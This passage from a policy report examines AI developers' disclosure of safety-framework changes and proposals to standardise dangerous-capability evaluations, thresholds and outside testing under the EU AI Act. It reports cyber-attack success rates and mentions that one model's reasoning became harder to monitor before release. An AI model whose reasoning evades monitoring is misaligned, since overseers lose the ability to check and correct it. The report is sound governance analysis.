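For 64% of the changes, a reader of the developer's account would not have learned which commitment had changed and in which direction. That figure includes changes the developer mentioned only in general terms, such as by announcing that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive. Developers did not mention 30% of the changes even in general terms. In one case, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from its threshold for how much a model may speed up AI research, while its announcement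 described the capability levels as "sharpened".

Leaving aside new commitments, 75% of the changes to the frameworks weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment. Developers failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write accounts of the changes may just be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

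The legal duties haven't visibly helped so far. The rate was 60% for the three revisions developers completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are far too few to judge the law. Zhu also used only public accounts, and the AI Office may receive fuller ones.

Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. They could also publish a redline, a copy with all the edits marked, as Anthropic has done for five of its seven revisions. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the markings showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear. Publishing a redline can also become box-ticking, because a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a dropped commitment.

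The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and the only other coders were AI models. Their codes largely matched his on whether an account mentioned a change at all, but much less on whether the mention was clear enough.

### Which answers are costly to fake

One way to judge a remedy for box-ticking is to ask how easily a company could comply with it and still be uninformative. Jinnath and Zhao suggest a minimum word count for explanations, but a company could meet it with almost no effort by having a chatbot expand "not applicable to our work" to 50 words.

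Random samples of a model's answers limit box-ticking much better than written descriptions do, because stock phrases can't replace them. The EU requires at least five from each relevant evaluation. To fake them, a company would have to invent records or choose them selectively, and both are harder to excuse than vague writing. Selective choice is the weak point because the company draws the samples itself. If one record in ten reveals a marking error, a random set of five has a 59% chance of containing none, so a company hiding errors would need fewer than two draws on average to get a clean set. The AI Office could prevent this by picking the records itself after the company has filed a checksum of its complete results.

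A sample question chosen by the company is easier to manipulate. If Alder wants its model to look safe, it can choose an easy question, because readers will find a low score on easy questions reassuring and won't be very alarmed by a high one. A real question still gives readers something to judge for themselves, and Alder can't reuse it for a different test. Drawing the question at random and then removing any hazardous details would solve most of the problem.

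Companies could also state in advance which results would prove their conclusions wrong. Alder would commit itself to little by promising to reconsider "if evidence of meaningful risk emerges", and to much more by promising stronger safeguards if the model scores above 60% with web search on LabRescue, Alder's laboratory test. The model scored 63% in that condition, so Alder would have had to add the safeguards or explain publicly why it had changed its mind. The COMPare results suggest that an outsider needs to hold a dated copy of such promises, and that somebody needs to compare it with the report later. Otherwise, Alder could change the threshold without telling anyone.

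An attestation puts a second organisation's reputation at stake. If it only confirms that the organisation received Alder's documents, it can be a stock phrase too, but Alder would find it much harder to get a favourable judgment of its elicitation without doing the work.

Graded criteria work well against vague answers. Under STREAM, a report that describes its elicitation only as "a range of state-of-the-art methods" gets no credit for elicitation, because the phrase contains none of the required details. Criteria do little against false answers, as the claims about code at NeurIPS show. The grader should be someone other than the author.

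Software could do some of the grading. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an experiment at NeurIPS in which a language model compared authors' checklist answers with their papers and listed discrepancies. This could catch honest mistakes with little effort. But a company could also run the same software on its own draft and reword the draft until no discrepancies were listed, without improving its testing.

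A regulator who asks follow-up questions is probably the best defence against box-ticking, because a vague answer only leads to another question. The trial by Blanco and colleagues supports this, though it involved a journal, not a regulator. The specialist needed about 11 minutes per item. At that rate, checking the 18 STREAM criteria that apply to a test like LabRescue would take a little over three hours, and a report with 20 such tests would take about 65 hours. Fifteen reports would take roughly 1,000 hours, about half of an official's working year. Dangerous capability evaluations may well take longer to check than clinical trials, but the AI Office could spend several times as long on them.

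The AI Office also has more power than a journal, since it can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. But its questions would need to be specific. The specialist in the trial asked authors for details such as the exact method they had used to randomise patients, and gave an example of a good answer. If the AI Office asked Alder only for "more information on elicitation", it might get another paragraph about state-of-the-art methods. It would learn more by asking how many attempts the model had at each question and which prompts Alder had tried and rejected.

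## Standardizing the tests and thresholds instead of the report

Alder and Birch, the imaginary companies with the virology test, could both report their number of attempts on the same template and still use different numbers. Some researchers therefore want to standardise the evaluation itself, such as the test method or the threshold.

### Uplift and safeguards in a standard format

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, is the closest to the reporting templates. It finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Companies have also mostly evaluated the version of a model they offer to everyone, and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which can give vetted researchers a model with looser restrictions. The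 AI Office also knows little about how companies respond when they find a new biological risk.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and identifies five priorities, three of which directly concern reporting:

- report biological uplift, the extra help a model gives, in a standardised format;
- report how well the safeguards against biological misuse work and how robust they are;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release.

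Another priority is to map each capability threshold to a named response. If Alder then reported that its model had reached a threshold, readers would also know what Alder had to do about it. The remaining priority is to evaluate the risks of trusted access.

A standard format for reporting uplift would have to specify a single baseline. OpenAI's definition of its High level compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, instead ask how much a model helps a non-expert plan an attack compared with public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Suppose novices score 20% on a planning exercise with the tools of 2021, 30% with today's public tools and 45% with Alder's model. Alder could truthfully report an uplift of 2.25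 times using the 2021 baseline or 1.5 times using today's.

GovAI had already published a more detailed proposal for safeguards in June, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Companies would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and break down the results by type of biological risk. They would also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, since a filter could catch every dangerous request by blocking everything. GovAI wants a separate report for each major way a company offers the model, which could be a lot of work. If Alder sold three levels of access on two platforms, it might need six sets of results.

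The biggest practical problem is probably getting uplift data. Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, and the Future of Life Institute found none on the models it assessed in 2026. Without trial results, companies might fill in a standard format with benchmark scores instead. Some of GovAI's recommendations also depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code of Practice.

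### A common floor for capability thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every company use the same minimum thresholds and the same procedure for measuring them. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues' simplest case concerns models that speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is roughly two years' worth of normal progress in one year, if AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. OpenAI's top threshold is developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". Anterola and colleagues propose a floor compatible with all three, which is progress at no less than five times the company's earlier trend for at least three months. They would measure progress with Epoch AI's ECI,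 an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

They applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was only 61 days older, so they went back one more model to cover three months:

| Period | First model | Last model | Gain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | Claude 3 Opus, 122 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 138 | 16 points | 357 days |
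| Latest progress | Claude Opus 4.5, 145 | Claude Mythos Preview, 161 | 16 points | 134 days |

The gains are equal, so the speed-up is 357/134, or 2.66 times the earlier trend. Mythos Preview would have needed to gain about 30 points in those 134 days to reach the floor. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from Anthropic's system card, so the scores are slightly imprecise, but an error of a point or two wouldn't change the conclusion.

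A more serious problem is that Anthropic calculated these scores with its own version of Epoch AI's index, which used a different set of benchmarks, and warned that they were not directly comparable with the public scores. The ratio of 2.66 is still meaningful because both gains come from Anthropic's version. If that version only shifted or stretched the public scale, the ratio would be the same. But if OpenAI calculated a ratio of 3.5 from the public index, a reader couldn't be sure that OpenAI was speeding up more than Anthropic, because the benchmarks might explain the difference. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of benchmarks has little effect on the trend, but their worked example still lacks the shared measurement that they consider half of harmonisation.

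The floor is also rather permissive. Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions imply the same amount of extra progress, if "several months" means three. A company gets 12 months ahead of its trend by moving at twice the normal pace for a year or five times the normal pace for three months. By this measure, Mythos Preview was 223 days ahead, or about seven months. But if AI caused Anthropic to sustain 2.66 times the normal pace for a full year, the company would cross its own threshold without reaching the common floor.

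The index also can't show whether progress sped up because of AI or because the company bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its cause.

### Hacking and biology

For cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues use a simulated company network on which AISI tests models. A full attack takes 32 steps. A model given 100 million tokens and a fixed harness would cross the lowest floor if its rate of completing the whole attack were distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both would have crossed it. In practice, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards for that level, while Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross.

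Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run is still enough. The chance of meeting the requirement therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would meet it 40% of the time with ten attempts and 92% of the time with 50. The rule requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, but they would also have to use the same number for every company.

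A model of expected harm underlies the cyber floor. It multiplies the number of attacks per year by their chance of success and the damage per success. Under Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in damage a year. To keep the added damage under $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of that level. Many of the inputs are the researchers' own estimates, and they present the percentages as illustrative. The floor doesn't depend on these figures, because the researchers justify it by the change from no completed attacks to some.

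They set no floor for biology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their lower thresholds in similar words, but no biological test combines coverage of the whole path to an attack, backing from several organisations and room for better models to score higher. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest. Uplift in those trials was 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5, just under a signal level of 2. The figures had no confidence intervals, so the increase between the two models could be chance.

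Shared minimum standards would require companies to give auditors access to sensitive information, such as how often people get past identity checks or safeguards. Someone would also have to enforce them. Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but not for ignoring a standard the company never adopted.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a high threshold is a poor guide to when a company should act. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its upper biology threshold, but added protective measures anyway. The post recommends lower warning levels tied to things developers can measure, such as how long participants in an uplift trial take to finish.

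### One outside tester for every model

Another proposal is to have independent organisations run the tests that companies now run themselves. Companies have run SWE-bench Verified, the software test, in different ways. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for several models, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. Anthropic later averaged 25 trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but only five for Mythos Preview. A model that solves 400 of the full 500 tasks, or 80%, could score anywhere from 79% to 84% on OpenAI's 477, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks it had solved.

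Under this proposal, Alder would give an outside tester access to a nearly final model at least a week before release. The tester would test it with the same method it used for Birch's model and publish the results on release day. If Alder thought the standard harness put its model at a disadvantage, the tester could also use Alder's harness and report both scores. Companies, governments and donors would jointly fund the tester so that it didn't depend on any one of them, and companies would have no seats on its board.

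Computing costs need not be prohibitive. Ten attempts at AISI's network test use up to a billion tokens in total, which would cost up to $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Developing new tests and hiring specialists would probably cost far more.

A week is also short, since the EU's safety chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. This schedule therefore suits automated benchmarks better than long studies of dangerous capabilities. A fixed list of tests would prevent Alder from choosing which ones the outsider ran and leaving out those on which its model did badly.

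Advocates of standard tests point to Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because a good safety rating helps them sell cars. The comparison is weaker for dangerous capabilities, since few customers would choose a model for scoring poorly on a virology test. A company might also prefer to avoid a high score just before release. Governments could provide a stronger incentive by buying only models that an outside body had tested.

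AISI's network test is the closest existing example of a standardized test, because AISI has run it on several OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same token budget. Results can still vary by chance when the tester is the same. AISI first reported three successes in ten attempts for Mythos Preview, then six in ten in a later evaluation. Shared testing also depends on companies' cooperation. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

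### A public list of judgement calls

Martino Lena doesn't want the AI Office to prescribe tests or thresholds, because she thinks the technology moves too fast for fixed safety standards. She wants it to keep a public taxonomy of the points at which companies make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. For each point, a company would record its decision and the principles behind it. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, Cofone (2026) shares her concern that AI companies increasingly set the standards by which others judge their systems.

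One entry could be how the company counted refusals. Alder might write that it counted them as wrong answers because it wanted to measure what ordinary customers could get. Birch might write that it counted them as successes because it preferred to overestimate a danger. The AI Office could then see which companies made unusual choices and question them.

Some of the decisions are about release rather than measurement. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model and relied mainly on its alignment as a safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone can't settle whether that was acceptable, because the answer depends partly on what people mean by "safe".

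This would probably take the least work of the four proposals, since companies have already made the decisions and would only have to explain them. The office could start with choices visible in public system cards. But Alder's and Birch's scores would be no more comparable. Companies could also fill the entries with stock phrases, especially as Martino Lena would not set a standard for what counts as a good justification. And the office would have to keep adding new judgement calls to the list as methods changed, or companies could treat anything missing from it as purely technical.

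### Leaks, worn-out tests and frozen methods

A shared test gives every company a reason to train on it, and even honest companies may accidentally train on published questions collected from the web. Keeping the questions private helps, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check. If the tester sends private questions through Alder's servers, Alder could record them. The tester would need either a reliable promise that Alder kept no logs or a copy of the model to run on the tester's own computers.

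Shared tests can also quickly become too easy. Top models already solve about 93% of Cybench, the hacking challenges that Anthropic, Meta and xAI all used. Anterola and colleagues suggest CyberGym as a possible test for a higher cyber floor and put the best published success rate on it at about 20%. But they note that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset with OpenAI's own harness, so the full test may soon become too easy as well. An index such as ECI can replace its benchmarks gradually as they become too easy, but each replacement may affect the trend.

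A standard harness may suit one developer's model better than another's. Reporting a second score from each developer's own harness partly solves this problem, and testers could also run every model in several shared harnesses to check whether the ranking changes.

The worry that standards will lock in poor methods seems strongest in biology. The Frontier Model Forum describes its account of capability assessments as a snapshot of a rapidly advancing science, and a number set today could remain in use after the evidence no longer supports it. Anterola and colleagues' decision not to set a biological floor yet is sensible for the same reason. But standards can be revised. Euro NCAP has changed its tests repeatedly and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

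### Who has taken up the proposals

As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have adopted any of the four proposals in full, but it is paying for related work. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million, with separate contracts for CBRN risks, hacking, loss of control, manipulation and wider social risks. The notice on AuftragSelect, a German procurement site, lists workshops to set thresholds and the development of evaluation tools that only the Commission can use.

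A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the CBRN contract. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group's three-year work will include risk models, thresholds, evaluation tools and "standardised reporting procedures for CBRN risks". This work overlaps closely with GovAI's proposal. SecureBio (2026) lists GovAI as a member of the group, so GovAI has a good chance of influencing the procedures, though it also stands to benefit if the AI Office wants them. SecureBio, which will develop the biological tests, previously won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

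The AI Office is also considering who should do the testing. It held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It invited experts to another workshop, on embedded evaluations, through the Commission's *Call for participants*. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. None of these steps yet commits an outside body to running the same tests on every model.

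The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus among companies on defining a biological threshold by help for non-experts, but not on how to measure it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators days after it withheld early access to Mythos 5.1 from AISI. No frontier developer appears to have adopted the proposed common floors for hacking or AI research.
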